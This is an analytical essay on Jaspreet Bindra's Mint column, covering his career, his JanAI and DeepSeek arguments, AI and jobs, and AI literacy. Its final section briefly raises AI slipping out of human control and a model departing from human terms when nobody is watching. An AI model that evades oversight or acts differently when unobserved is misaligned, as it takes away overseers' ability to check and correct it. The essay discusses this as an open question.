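# Jaspreet Bindra's Mint column: how it explains AI to Indian business readers

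## The column, its author and its move from digital transformation to generative AI

Jaspreet Bindra is an Indian technology consultant and former corporate executive who has long written an opinion column in Mint, an English-language business newspaper. Before 2020, his public work focused on digital transformation, or rebuilding a company's operations, products and business model around digital technology. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. He explains both subjects to people who run businesses and do not write software, and he earns his living advising and training similar people.

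### Mint and the fortnightly slot

HT Media, the Delhi group behind the Hindustan Times, launched Mint in 2007. Judging by an ordinary issue, its readers are probably managers, investors and salaried professionals. The Mumbai edition of 28 November 2025 covered paint makers fighting for market share, telecom companies resisting a regulator's plan to fine them for faulty financial reports, start-ups buying other start-ups, the effect of India's new labour codes on employees' gratuity and leave, and retiring alone. It also ran an article headlined "Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening", so Bindra's readers could find a more sceptical view of AI than his in the same newspaper.

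His column has appeared in Mint's Mumbai, Kolkata, Hyderabad and Ahmedabad editions. The year it began is not established; the conference organiser ad:tech calls it only "long-standing" on an undated speaker page, *Jaspreet Bindra*. Both ad:tech and the training company NIIT, on its *Speaker* page for a 2024 event, describe the column as fortnightly, and the dates of four columns are consistent with this. *Can generative AI create a new religion that all could embrace?* (2023) came out on Friday 13 October, and three columns in early 2025 also came out on Fridays, on 17 January, 14 February and 11 April. The gaps between the four are 33, two and four fortnights, which fits a slot every second Friday but does not show that Bindra filled each one.

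The latest column found is *The 2026 Impact Summit could become the Bretton Woods of AI* (2025), published on Thursday 31 July 2025, a day earlier than usual. Bindra may have written more since then, as many of his columns are behind a paywall and the search could have missed them.

Bindra also writes for other outlets, including the Economic Times and the Times of India, and some of his better-known ideas come from outside Mint. He argued in the magazine Business Today for JanAI, his name for AI that India would build as a public good, first in *What should India's AI model look like?* (2023) and again in March 2025.

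### From Mahindra to the training business

*Profile* (2023), a career summary on the document-sharing site Issuu, dates Bindra's corporate jobs from 1994 to 2017. In a May 2026 podcast interview, the think tank Carnegie India introduced him as a former general manager in the Tata Group, a former regional director at Microsoft India and a former group chief digital officer at Mahindra, a conglomerate that makes tractors and cars and also has finance and software businesses. Indian Speaker Bureau's *Jaspreet Bindra* page instead lists his Mahindra title as senior vice president for digital transformation. Much of his later writing is advice for people in jobs like his old ones, or for their bosses.

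He then went back to university, and by June 2023 he had finished a master's degree in AI, ethics and society at Cambridge, taught with the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. ChatGPT had come out barely seven months earlier, too recently for him to have enrolled after its release, so he had committed himself to studying AI, and its ethics in particular, before ChatGPT made AI a boardroom topic. *In conversation with Jaspreet Bindra*, a November 2023 interview on Mint's technology podcast, included being a student at the end of a career among its themes.

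His consulting business has changed its name, but its work has stayed much the same. In 2020 the firm was Digital Matters, which, according to Entrepreneur India's *Jaspreet Bindra* page, did "Advisory and Consulting work on Digital Transformation and Digital Technologies like AI, Blockchain". The ad:tech page uses the same phrase to describe Tech Whisperer Limited, his British company, with "the Future of Work" added at the end. The customers are companies that want help deciding what to do about new technology.

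AI&Beyond, the newer firm, also serves organisations. It sells AI literacy, meaning enough knowledge of AI to use it well and judge its output and risks. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *India's AI leap*, a Free Press Journal article, that AI&Beyond built the curriculum for Yuva.ai, an AI literacy platform for mobile phones that the government launched with its electronics and IT ministry. Kanchwala also writes that the company has worked on public understanding of AI for "the better part of a decade". That claim seems to fit Bindra himself better than the company, since the 2024 NIIT profile mentions no firm of his except Tech Whisperer.

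### Before ChatGPT

In September 2015, while still a corporate executive, Bindra wrote *Turning Your Company Digital in India* (2015) for the website of the broadcaster NDTV. He began with the companies then widely held up as models, Google, Amazon and Uber abroad and Flipkart and Snapdeal at home, and agreed that they were changing how people thought about management and business models. But he argued that an established company could not join them just by releasing an app. Bindra (2015) defined becoming digital as "a wholesale, long-term change" that would take three to five years and might never end. On his account, a company that treats the work as a product launch will have barely started when the product ships, so its executives need patience and money for the years that follow.

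His first book, published in 2019, had the same purpose but covered more technologies. *The Tech Whisperer: On Digital Transformation and the Technologies that Enable it* promised to simplify new technologies and show companies how to use them. Its publisher, Penguin India, lists AI, blockchain, genomics, extended reality, 5G, the Internet of Things, drones and robots, and calls each of them "an earthquake". Penguin lists AI first, but in the extract on its site Bindra begins with blockchain, and says he has two good reasons for doing so. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. By 2020, Entrepreneur India reported, he had given a TEDx talk on blockchain and sat on the advisory board of Blockchained India, an association of enthusiasts and developers.

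Nineteen days after ChatGPT's release, Bindra's attention was still partly on Web3. On 19 December 2022 Ashoka University, where he teaches, published Bindra (2022), on Web3 and the creator economy, in *Between Classes & Office Hours*. Web3 is the idea of rebuilding online services on blockchains, so that people can own and sell what they make there without a large platform in between. Bindra neatly introduces the topic through the error code 402, "payment required", which the web's inventors set aside and never finished. Hardly anyone has seen it, although the related code 404, "not found", is familiar to everyone.

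All of this evidence for the earlier period comes from Bindra's book, his profiles and his articles for other outlets. It shows what he was writing and selling before November 2022, but it is a weaker guide to what he wrote for Mint in those years, so the contrast that follows is between two periods of his work as a whole.

### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), which learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. By repeating that prediction, the model can write an answer, a summary or a computer program. Earlier AI in business had mostly worked in the background, scoring loans or ranking search results, but managers could try ChatGPT at their desks without asking the IT department.

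By May 2023 Bindra was one of Mint's regular writers on generative AI. The public relations agency MSL surveyed the Indian conversation about the subject in *Cockpit EP1 Generative AI India* (2023). It counted nine tweets linking to opinion articles in Mint, the most of any publisher, and named Bindra among the writers, along with Siddharth Pai and Parmy Olson. The count is small and covers several writers, so it shows only that Bindra had taken up the subject early.

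His professional profiles show the change more steadily. In 2020, the sentence about Digital Matters put digital transformation first and gave AI as an example of a technology that served it. In June 2023, *Profile* listed AI first, followed by generative AI, Web3, the future of work and digital transformation. A year later, NIIT introduced him as a "well-known AI thought leader" who spoke on AI, Web3 and the future of work, without mentioning digital transformation. Such profiles are advertising, and they reflect what conference organisers will pay for at least as much as what a speaker thinks. Indian Speaker Bureau still lists him under digital transformation and blockchain, on a page that already mentions AI&Beyond.

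Bindra's columns go beyond the subjects a consultant would need to write about. His October 2023 column, for example, considers AI and religious division. It opens with a question from his host at a school where he had been speaking, who asked whether AI could help create a faith that every other faith could embrace. Bindra then describes earlier attempts, including the Mughal emperor Akbar's "Religion of God" of 1582, the Bahá'ís, Unitarian Universalism and Theosophy. Eight years earlier, he had been telling the same class of reader, business executives, how long it takes to change a firm.

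At the turn of 2025 he spread twelve predictions over three columns. The first two dealt with relations between humans and AI and with AI agents, systems that act towards a goal, for example by using software, rather than only answering questions. If a delivery is late, a chatbot can draft a complaint to the supplier, while an agent can look up the order, send the complaint and enter the new date in the schedule. The third column, *The ethics of AI will prove more important than the technology* (2025), covered ethics and literacy and predicted that chat would replace search. In February, *AI is taking a K-shaped path that opens up opportunities for India* (2025) discussed cheaper models after the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough. In April, in *Being AI in the age of humans* (2025), he asked how AI should learn to live among people, and admitted that he had too often asked the reverse,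 how people are to thrive in an age of AI. The July column compared the AI summit that New Delhi would host in 2026 with Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that designed the post-war monetary system.

The second book fits Bindra's later work as closely as the first fitted his earlier work. Juggernaut Books published it in 2025, and A Suitable Agency gives its full title as *Winning with AI: Your Guide to AI Literacy*. It focuses on one technology, where the first book covered eight. The subtitle also shifts from digital transformation, which a company goes through, to the individual reader's AI literacy.

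Since moving to AI, Bindra has continued to write for people without technical training and to play down the technology itself. In 2015 he treated an app or a website as the least of what a company needed, and the headline of his January 2025 column put the technology below its ethics. He also still looks for turning points. The publisher's account of his first book used the image of earthquakes, and his February 2025 column picks out two "pivotal moments" in three years, the releases of ChatGPT and of DeepSeek's model. That winter, Mint's byline identified him as a founder of AI&Beyond and as the author of *The Tech Whisperer*, using a book about digital transformation as a credential for a columnist on AI.

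Bindra still writes for managers, in the sense that managers buy the paper and organisations hire his firms, but his advice is now also addressed to India as a whole. When he wrote for NDTV in 2015, he advised companies on what to do. In his 2025 columns he often writes about what "we" should do, and "we" usually means India. The summary above the February column says the country should go for low-cost AI that works for a whole population, and the one above the July column has India laying down "how AI should serve us". A manager who agrees with all of this may still have to work out what their own company should do.

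## How the columns explain AI and what they advise India to build

Bindra explains AI mostly by comparing it with something managers already know, such as the post-covid economy or an earlier change in how people shop. The comparisons make his columns easy to follow, and some are also part of his argument, especially in early 2025, when he cited the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a reason for India to pursue cheap AI.

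### How he builds a column

Bindra's columns often include a news event, a familiar comparison, the consequence for business and advice for India. The DeepSeek columns seem to follow that order, but the order varies elsewhere, and several columns begin differently.

*DeepSeek's success is a pivotal moment for AI democratization* (Bindra, 2025), published on 31 January, comes close to the formula. It opens with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 3,000 doctoral-level questions. Bindra calls the exam a new Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. The comparison is loose, since almost any human would fail the exam. Only three models scored close to 10%, including DeepSeek's R1. Bindra then turns to the stock market, where shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had fallen 17%.

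The summary above the column adds the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's consumption of coal, because cheaper steam power found many new uses. Bindra likewise expects AI use to grow as costs drop, but people buy more of most things when the price falls. The paradox occurs only if use grows faster than efficiency, so that the world needs more chips and electricity than before. An investor holding Nvidia shares that week needed to know whether that would happen. If each answer needs half the computing and people ask for 50% more answers, total computing falls by a quarter.

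Bindra gave the news less room in his predictions series. *We should expect 12 AI trends to stand out in 2025* (Bindra, 2024) mentioned the rival December launches of OpenAI and Google only to "look beyond these skirmishes" before listing the trends. Most of the first four follow the pattern "X is the new Y": English is the new coding language, AI is the new user interface, and AI and humans are the new creators. Such phrases are easy to remember and show a manager what may be replaced, but they are vaguer about how far the replacement goes. For example, someone can now describe a program in English and get working code, though a person still has to notice when the code does the wrong thing.

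Two weeks later, in *This year will be about Agentic AI making big waves*, Bindra (2025) opened by saying that ChatGPT had dominated 2023, LLMs had flourished in 2024, and 2025 would belong to agents. He explained agents as AI to which humans give "agency" and the power to act. In a Bluesky post that day, Bindra (2025) added that he meant neither spy-novel agents nor travel agents.

This is a good definition for a beginner because it makes clear that an agent can act because somebody let it. It is less useful to a manager who has to decide how much to allow. Software that can read the order book and software that can pay suppliers both have some agency, but a mistake by the second costs far more. The example of a human travel agent, which Bindra dismissed, would have helped here. The customer sets the dates and the budget, the agent books within them, and both know who is responsible for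 a wrong ticket.

*Marketers should adapt to the new customer in this age of AI* (Bindra, 2024) also began with an occasion, in this case ChatGPT's second birthday and two marketing conferences at which Bindra had just spoken. It then named contact centres, creative work, software development and marketing as the business functions most exposed to AI. When announcing the column, Bindra said that marketers had already moved from the "Industrial customer" of the years before the internet to a "Digital Customer" used to Amazon and Google, and that the "AI customer" comes next. Marketers can take some comfort from having managed one such change before. But the three labels can make it look as if each kind of customer replaces the last, whereas the same person may ask a chatbot about washing machines and then buy one in a shop. The headline's advice is for marketers and does not mention India.

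Other columns fit the formula even less. The October 2023 column on religion started with a question at a school, Bindra's last set of predictions went straight to prediction nine, and in April 2025 he opened with an idea from his earlier writing that he wanted to correct. He used the full sequence mainly in early 2025, when an AI model was the business news of the week.

### The K-shaped path

Economists name recoveries after the letters they resemble on a chart. In a V-shaped recovery, output drops and soon climbs back. In a K-shaped recovery, some industries and households rise after the shared fall while others keep sinking, and the national average does not show the split. In his column of 14 February 2025, Bindra reminded readers that economists had used the term "K-shaped" for the uneven revival after covid, and wrote that the same seemed to be happening to LLMs.

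Before making the comparison, Bindra conceded that doubts about DeepSeek's "unbelievably low cost" of $5.6 million had grown. He argued that DeepSeek still mattered because an open-source model was now almost as good as a proprietary one, and Chinese models were as good as American ones. Yet investors still had confidence in the American companies, which had announced around $350 billion of AI spending for the year. OpenAI and SoftBank were also continuing with Stargate, a $500 billion American project. He then asked what would happen to foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build applications, and where India would be.

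These facts suggest that one arm of the K is the American companies spending hundreds of billions on proprietary models, and the other is cheaper, more open models like DeepSeek's. India cannot match the American companies' spending, but by Bindra's account DeepSeek had shown that such models could be nearly as good. This leads to the summary's advice that India should pursue "cost-efficient AI that democratizes access and offers population-scale solutions".

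In the K, cheap and expensive models could both keep growing, and a country could choose which side to join. This corrects a hasty reading of the DeepSeek news, that cheap models had made expensive ones pointless. Readers could also use the K to think about a split market without knowing how LLMs work.

But readers can't tell from the letter what the vertical axis measures. In the economic version, people on the lower arm are losing income. If the axis for AI measures cost, India should want to be on the lower arm, but if it measures capability or profit, Bindra would be recommending the losing side.

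The K also combines three distinctions that need not go together: cheap or expensive, open or closed, and Chinese or American. By October 2026, an open Chinese model was no longer always cheaper than a closed American one. Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro with a promise to release it as an open-weight model, which others can download and run themselves. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its price as $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $10 per million of output. That was half the price of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol.

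Bindra had also changed his reasons within a fortnight. On 31 January he wrote that people were hailing DeepSeek for how little time and money it had taken, not for its performance. By 14 February the cost was in doubt and performance had become the reason, but his advice still rested on low cost.

### JanAI and the India Stack

"Cost-efficient AI" could mean training Indian models or making good use of other people's. Outside Mint, Bindra has been clear that India should train its own. Three days before the K-shape column, he shared an article he had written for the broadcaster CNBC-TV18. The article's summary says India can now build its own model, "actually, multiple models". He argues for this most fully in the two Business Today articles on JanAI.

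Bindra wrote *What should India's AI model look like?* (2023) with Sudhir Tiwari of the software consultancy Thoughtworks. They observe that large technology companies lead AI in the United States, while in China companies work with the government. They propose a "third path", in which India would treat generative AI as it treated identity and payments.

Aadhaar, the identity system, gives residents a twelve-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans, so banks and welfare offices can check who they are. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds, whichever payment apps the payer and recipient use. Both are valuable largely because other organisations can build on them. For example, a start-up that wants to offer payments can connect to UPI instead of striking a deal with every bank. People call this set of shared systems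 the India Stack, and Bindra and Tiwari credit it with giving 1.4 billion Indians a digital identity and handling almost half the world's digital payments.

JanAI would add a layer of language models, which they call BharatLLM. The government, the IT industry and technical institutes would build it together. Companies would then fine-tune it, training it further for particular jobs, and start-ups would connect to it alongside ChatGPT. JanAI would also have safeguards based on Indian ideas of privacy, which the two men consider more collective than Western ones. In *JanAI, not GenAI*, a Dataquest interview, Bindra described JanAI as an ethics model as well as a delivery model.

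In the second article, *India must build its own LLMs and apps* (March 2025), Bindra asks for much more: Indian chips, data centres, LLMs, applications and basic research. He cites DeepSeek's R1 as proof that a country can build foundation models with fewer, older chips. But he expects most of the value to come from applications, and thinks India would stand out by how it delivered AI to 1.4 billion people. A reader could accept all of this and still ask why the underlying model has to be Indian.

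The software developer Kailash Nadh had put that question in January. An Aadhaar number lasts a lifetime and UPI becomes more useful with every bank that joins, but a language model starts to fall behind soon after its release, and keeping up means paying for training repeatedly. In *DeepSeek, AI sovereignty, and India*, Nadh (2025) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same news as Bindra. He argued that if DeepSeek's cost claims were true, the need for hardware had already fallen enormously, and strong models were becoming a commodity that anyone could download. He therefore wanted India to spend on universities and research, and accept that the results would take ten or twenty years, rather than tie its independence to LLMs or chips, which he called "transient artifacts".

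Another weakness in the comparison with public goods is the cost of running a model. Bindra and Tiwari liken the India Stack to clean air, which one person can breathe without leaving less for the next. A model's file can be shared in the same way because copying it costs almost nothing, but every answer the model produces takes up time on an expensive chip. A free service for 1.4 billion people would therefore cost more to run as people used it more.

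Bindra's March article partly answers Nadh's objection, since it also calls for deep research and admits that India is "severely behind" in it. A stronger reply is that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models, which, according to Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026), set off a debate in India about sovereign AI. A public Indian model would have given some protection against losing access, but so would a foreign open-weight model already on an Indian server, since no government can switch it off from abroad. The order is therefore a good argument against relying only on rented models, but a weaker one for training one from scratch. The argument for training from scratch would become stronger if foreign companies stopped releasing open weights, and India would then need the skilled people Nadh wants to train.

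### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the famous cost figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage of training | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
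| Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek states that the $5.6 million total excludes its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total is for renting chips, so it also excludes salaries. It applies to V3, released in December 2024, but Bindra's January column attached it to R1, the later model that DeepSeek built on V3. NITI Aayog (2025), the Indian government's think tank, was more careful, tying the figure to V3 and adding "if these claims hold true".

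The $5.6 million figure is credible as the price of the final training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas based on a model's size and training data to estimate about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's training was also efficient. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). At the same $2 an hour, that comes to about $62 million, or eleven times DeepSeek's bill. The gap is large, but smaller than the one in Bindra's January column, which compared $5.6 million with the "hundreds of millions" spent by OpenAI and others.

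A newcomer would have to pay for much of what DeepSeek left out. The American institute Ai2 gives some idea of these costs in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on training a 32-billion-parameter model. To choose one setting for one stage of post-training, Ai2 ran four versions at once, each on 256 chips, for 36 hours. Those runs used almost 37,000 chip hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek listed for all of V3's post-training. An Indian laboratory could avoid some of these trials by copying DeepSeek's published methods, but it should not budget $5.6 million for a rival to V3. Bindra was right to report the doubts in February, but in March he again used DeepSeek as proof of affordability without mentioning them.

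### Build, adapt or adopt

India has since built its own models. At a Delhi summit in February 2026, Sarvam, the company the government had chosen for this work, released two that an Indian team had trained on Indian data with government computing power. ICAI's *India’s Sovereign AI Surge* lists Gnani.ai and BharatGen as showing models there too. This is a good part of what Bindra and Tiwari had asked for. They had also hoped India would serve other countries, and Gateway House, a foreign policy think tank, writes that India is offering its digital infrastructure and low-cost models to more than 45 countries.

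The models have not made India self-reliant, however. ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026) makes this point in its headline, and a second ThePrint article blames years of underinvestment in computing, a late start and deep reliance on foreign cloud companies. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in *India’s AI Wedding Buffet*, calls the country's foundation models "promising but narrow".

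Meanwhile, the free alternative has become very good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, an American model from Amazon, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January. Estimates vary with the tests used. The similarly titled *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

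That last analysis also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out. Bindra's statement that an open model was "almost as good" was therefore fair when he made it, though that was an unusually good month for open models. Even an eight-month lag would hardly matter for explaining a welfare form or summarising a contract.

India can also adapt a foreign model, which costs far less than training one from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists two models with 70 billion parameters each. Apertus, Switzerland's public model, took about six million chip hours to train from scratch, while adapting Meta's Llama for South-East Asian languages took about 76,000, roughly an eightieth as many. The adapted model inherited Meta's choices along with its work. The Swiss got a national model with its data and training code released as well as its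 weights, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counts as rare. Those advantages are expensive for a government that mainly wants a model to handle its languages.

Several Indian and regional researchers have taken positions between building and adopting. The Singapore institute ISAS (2026) explores a "layered, middle path". Takshashila's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026) goes further and advises India against building the next frontier model. Its example is an app that identifies crop pests using a specialised model trained on local soils, weather and crop diseases, with a small language model that lets the farmer talk to it in her own language. This is much like the population-scale AI Bindra describes, and it doesn't require an Indian rival to ChatGPT.

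Takshashila sees the shortage as one of data, and the JanAI proposal is weakest on this point. Bindra and Tiwari would train BharatLLM on the "rich data" that the India Stack generates, but those are payment and identity records, and a language model learns from text. Carnegie India points out that global technology companies hold most of the data Indians produce online, and recommends building up "digital public data" in many languages. For some languages, people would first have to collect it. Shaastra reports that Chameli, a community coordinator from the Ho tribe, was studying how villagers forage for a mushroom they call *gein*, and no translation model could give her the Hindi word for it.

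## What the column says about jobs, human control and catastrophic risk

Bindra's advice to India assumes that people will keep deciding what AI is for. He defended that assumption in April 2025. It also shapes what he tells workers about their jobs and helps explain why he is fairly calm about AI's dangers.

### The age of humans

In *Being AI in the age of humans*, Bindra writes that AI is more than 60 years old, but talk of an "age of AI" became popular only after ChatGPT, as did the idea that humans must learn to survive under AI's dominance. He admits that he helped spread this idea by telling readers that as AI grew more powerful, they should rediscover their curiosity, passion and connection with others rather than become more like AI. He stands by that advice but now questions the story behind it, in which machines rise and people struggle to stay relevant.

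Bindra argues that this is still the age of humans. People create the models, derive meaning, draft the regulations and face the consequences of their mistakes, he says, and "AI does none of this independently". He concludes that anyone who imagines AI replacing humans has misunderstood both the role of technology and how adaptable people are.

However, Bindra bases a conclusion about the future on premises that describe April 2025, and the first premise already needs qualifying. In a May 2026 Carnegie India interview, published as *AI Literacy and the Future of Work in India* (Ranjan and Bindra 2026), he said he hardly knew any good software engineers who did not use AI tools. Software engineers build AI models, so they are probably using AI to make the next ones. As long as people direct that work, Bindra can still say that AI does none of it independently. But he could say this both when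 a person does the work with AI's help and when a person checks work that AI has done. In the second case, people stay in control only as long as they understand the work well enough to see what is wrong with it.

The premise about regulation has held up better. Governments still write the rules, as the US order against foreigners' use of two Anthropic models showed. But that order also shows that Bindra's "we" groups together people in different positions. Americans made the models and wrote the order, while some of the people who lost access were in India. Indian managers face the consequences but have hardly any part in building the models.

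The claim that only people derive meaning is hard to test, but it seems right at least in the sense that a sales forecast matters only to somebody who has to live with the sales. The premise about consequences is the safest, since a model can't lose income over a bad decision. It also gives Bindra's conclusion the least support, because people would still face the consequences of AI if they stopped making the decisions, just as a passenger faces the consequences of a driver's mistakes without controlling the car.

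Bindra's conclusion also confuses two meanings of "replace", taking control from humanity and taking people's jobs. Humanity could stay in charge of AI while a company run by and for people needed half as many employees.

### Who takes the job

Since 2023 Bindra has told audiences that AI will not take their jobs, but that someone using AI could. He said so at Mint's Digital Innovation Summit on 9 June 2023, according to a report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, and urged professionals to "recalibrate" and embrace generative AI as a tool. In December 2024 he used almost the same words on Bluesky to announce his column for marketers. He made the claim most firmly with Anuj Magazine, his co-founder at AI&Beyond. In *How to build AI literacy and become a power user*, a Mint column of 9 July, Bindra and Magazine (2025) told readers that the person who takes their job will be "a human being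 who has embraced AI", and that the difference between the two people is AI literacy. The line under the column's headline uses "may" instead of "will".

The saying also circulates outside India, and it is unclear who said it first. An article from ISACA, an association for IT audit, risk and security professionals, ends by endorsing a Harvard Business Review headline with the same message, that humans with AI will replace humans without it.

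The advice is sensible for an individual worker. INSEAD Knowledge reports that McKinsey is piloting a recruitment test in which applicants complete tasks with the firm's own AI tool, and assessors look at how they prompt it and what they do with its answers. An applicant who has never used a chatbot will presumably do badly.

But the saying is about who gets the job, and workers also need to know how many jobs there will be. Suppose ten people handle a company's invoices, and AI lets each do the work of two. If the number of invoices stays the same, the company needs only five people, and it will probably keep those who are good at using AI. The saying would be true, but half the jobs would be gone. Even if all ten had learned to use AI equally well, five would still have to leave.

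In *Advancements in AI and Machine Learning*, Ashoka University, where Bindra teaches, also expects AI to reduce the number of people in day-to-day operational jobs and increase demand for people who can use agents properly. On The GenAIrous Podcast, recorded around mid-2024, Bindra described a Microsoft and LinkedIn report about people who use AI at work without permission. He said some also keep quiet about it because they fear their boss will decide that the tool is doing the work and they are redundant.

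Bindra answers the objection by saying that demand will grow. He told the podcast that the demand for software is "infinite", and that if you ask executives where their projects are stuck, they will say the IT department. An IT services company could therefore keep its staff and produce five times as much software. As with the Jevons paradox, everyone keeps their job only if customers buy five times as much. If they buy three times as much, the company needs 60% of its staff. A backlog in the IT department is good evidence that demand exceeds supply today, but not that it is five times as large.

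Bindra's example from customer service is the airline IndiGo, where by his account bots were handling 60% or 70% of the simplest queries. The airline had not yet cut staff, who instead spent more time on complicated problems. He expected some employers to use AI to help their staff and others to use it to replace them, depending on the country and the outlook of the company's leaders. He cited estimates that 10% to 15% of jobs would go and expected new ones to outnumber them, but admitted that nobody knew the figures.

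His confidence in the new jobs comes from history. In his interview with Ranjan, he recalled Indians protesting in the streets against computers. Stenographers did disappear, but computing gave India its IT industry, with more jobs and better pay than before. This is a fair point about the country, but it is less reassuring for the stenographers, since a typist who lost her job in Mumbai gained little when a software company hired engineers in Bangalore.

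Recent hiring supports the objection more than the saying. In *AI is gutting the next generation of talent*, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that openings for new graduates at American tech companies had already halved. Three weeks after the literacy column, Mint carried Ellis and Bindley's (2025) *AI Is Wrecking an Already Fragile Job Market for College Graduates*, about employers who no longer wanted juniors. A Chicago recruiter's marketing clients had almost stopped asking for entry-level staff, and the dating app Grindr was hiring experienced engineers and passing over some coders straight from university.

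Those vacancies never opened, so nobody using AI took the jobs from anyone. The people who missed out also don't fit Bindra's theory. He told Ranjan that students are "much faster" than executives and more comfortable with AI. If AI literacy decided who got work, employers should have been competing for new graduates. At Grindr, experience seems to have mattered more than AI literacy.

Evidence from India points the same way but is weaker. On 21 November 2025 Mint ran the headline "Automation hits tech jobs as GCCs too dial back on hiring". GCCs, or global capability centres, are the offices where foreign companies do their own IT and back-office work in India. The marketing newsletter Paul Writer mentions a steep drop in campus hiring plans at Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT company, but gives no figure. Companies can also cut such plans because their clients are spending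 less.

Harvard Career Services' *How AI is changing the nature of entry level work* (2026) passes on a more hopeful view, close to Bindra's. It accepts that entry-level hiring has dropped significantly but describes this as a reset, after which graduates will work with AI and take on more important tasks sooner. It adds that companies may be making a mistake by hiring fewer juniors, because they risk overloading their experienced staff. If so, some of the jobs should return once employers notice, though that may be too late for 2026 graduates.

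### AI literacy and the people who sell it

Bindra's remedy is AI literacy, which he distinguishes from training. He told Ranjan that training means showing people where to click in one product, such as Microsoft's Copilot. Literacy is like knowing English grammar, after which nobody needs training for each new novel. He has three "laws" of AI literacy. The first is that everyone needs to be AI literate, though not everyone needs to be an expert. The second is that literacy will come to mean reading, writing, arithmetic and using AI in all of them. The third is that whatever companies, governments and schools spend on AI will be wasted unless people are AI literate.

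The book he wrote with Magazine turns this into five steps, named after what a child learns to do: read, write, add, think and do. A beginner first uses AI to take in information, for example by having it summarise a report, and then to produce text or video. The third step is analysis, the fourth is using AI as a "second brain" for new ideas, and the fifth is getting agents to carry out tasks. A manager could use the list to see which steps a team has never tried.

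The grammar comparison fits less well with what Bindra says next. The book is a year old and already partly out of date, and he is thinking of adding steps such as drawing and orchestrating, whereas English grammar changes little in a year. He says his boot camps, which last four or five hours, are enough to get people excited and trying out tools, but learning a language takes much longer. Some of what he calls literacy seems closer to training in several tools instead of one.

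He also wants policy to follow a line he remembers from someone in Sweden, "We don't protect jobs, we protect workers". The distinction is useful because a government that tries to preserve a dying occupation may leave its workers less prepared for the next one. But the protection Bindra describes is for workers to learn new skills. They would also need an income while they learned and a job afterwards, and he did not discuss who would provide either.

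Bindra and Magazine founded a company that sells AI literacy, so when they tell Mint's readers that it separates those who keep their jobs from those who lose them, they are promoting their own product and giving readers a reason to fear going without it. The host of the GenAIrous podcast had a similar interest, because he runs upGrad Enterprise, which sells courses in generative AI. The third law is especially convenient for someone who sells training. Bindra supports it with an MIT study that, as he recalls it, found that 95% of generative AI start-ups fail to scale, and he says that unprepared users were a big reason. But a project can also fail because the tool is poor or does not suit the work, and training users would not fix either problem.

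Bindra has a reasonable defence. He was already telling people to learn AI in June 2023, and a year later he described AI&Beyond on The GenAIrous Podcast as a company he was still building. The belief may well have led to the business, although he was already advising companies on AI by then. The course his firm made for the government is on public learning sites such as Khan Academy. He believes nearly half a million people have registered, but says only that "a bunch of them" have taken it. When asked whether his method would work for a shopkeeper in rural Maharashtra, he said he did not know because he had never taught one. Employers like McKinsey also seem to want the skill he teaches.

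Bindra's business probably affects what he emphasises more than whether he believes what he writes. Training can help one applicant get a job over another, but it can do little about how many jobs a company offers. He has spent three years on the question of who gets hired, when the invoice clerks would need to know how many jobs there will be.

### Whether AI will kill us all

In November 2023 Bindra was asked on Mint's technology podcast whether AI would one day kill us all, but Mint's summary of the episode doesn't include his answer. The following year, on The GenAIrous Podcast, he listed the ethical problems of AI, beginning with the environment, privacy, bias, plagiarism and copyright, and ending with the fear of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and whether anyone could control it. He then moved on to regulation without saying how likely he thought a disaster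 was or how one might happen.

The subject came up again in January 2025, in the last of Bindra's columns on trends. Under the headline was a warning, possibly written by an editor, that AI could be the future of humanity and that "we must not let it slip out of our control". Bindra himself sounded more resigned in his first prediction, that chat would replace search. He thought a chatbot would never be as accurate as a traditional search engine, yet called the trend "irreversible". This raises the question of what human control means if people cannot turn back from a less accurate way of finding information.

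Three months later he wanted AI to learn to thrive among us "on our terms". A large part of this problem is what researchers call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it, even when it is capable enough to find ways around their instructions. Bindra's phrase states the aim well, but a manager would still need to know how anyone could check that a model would keep to those terms when nobody was watching. Thorbecke (2025) took a similar line in Mint that June. In *Colleagues or overlords*, she complained of too much fear-mongering about AI and discussed a Japanese researcher who wants AI safety to aim at a friendly partnership between people and machines.

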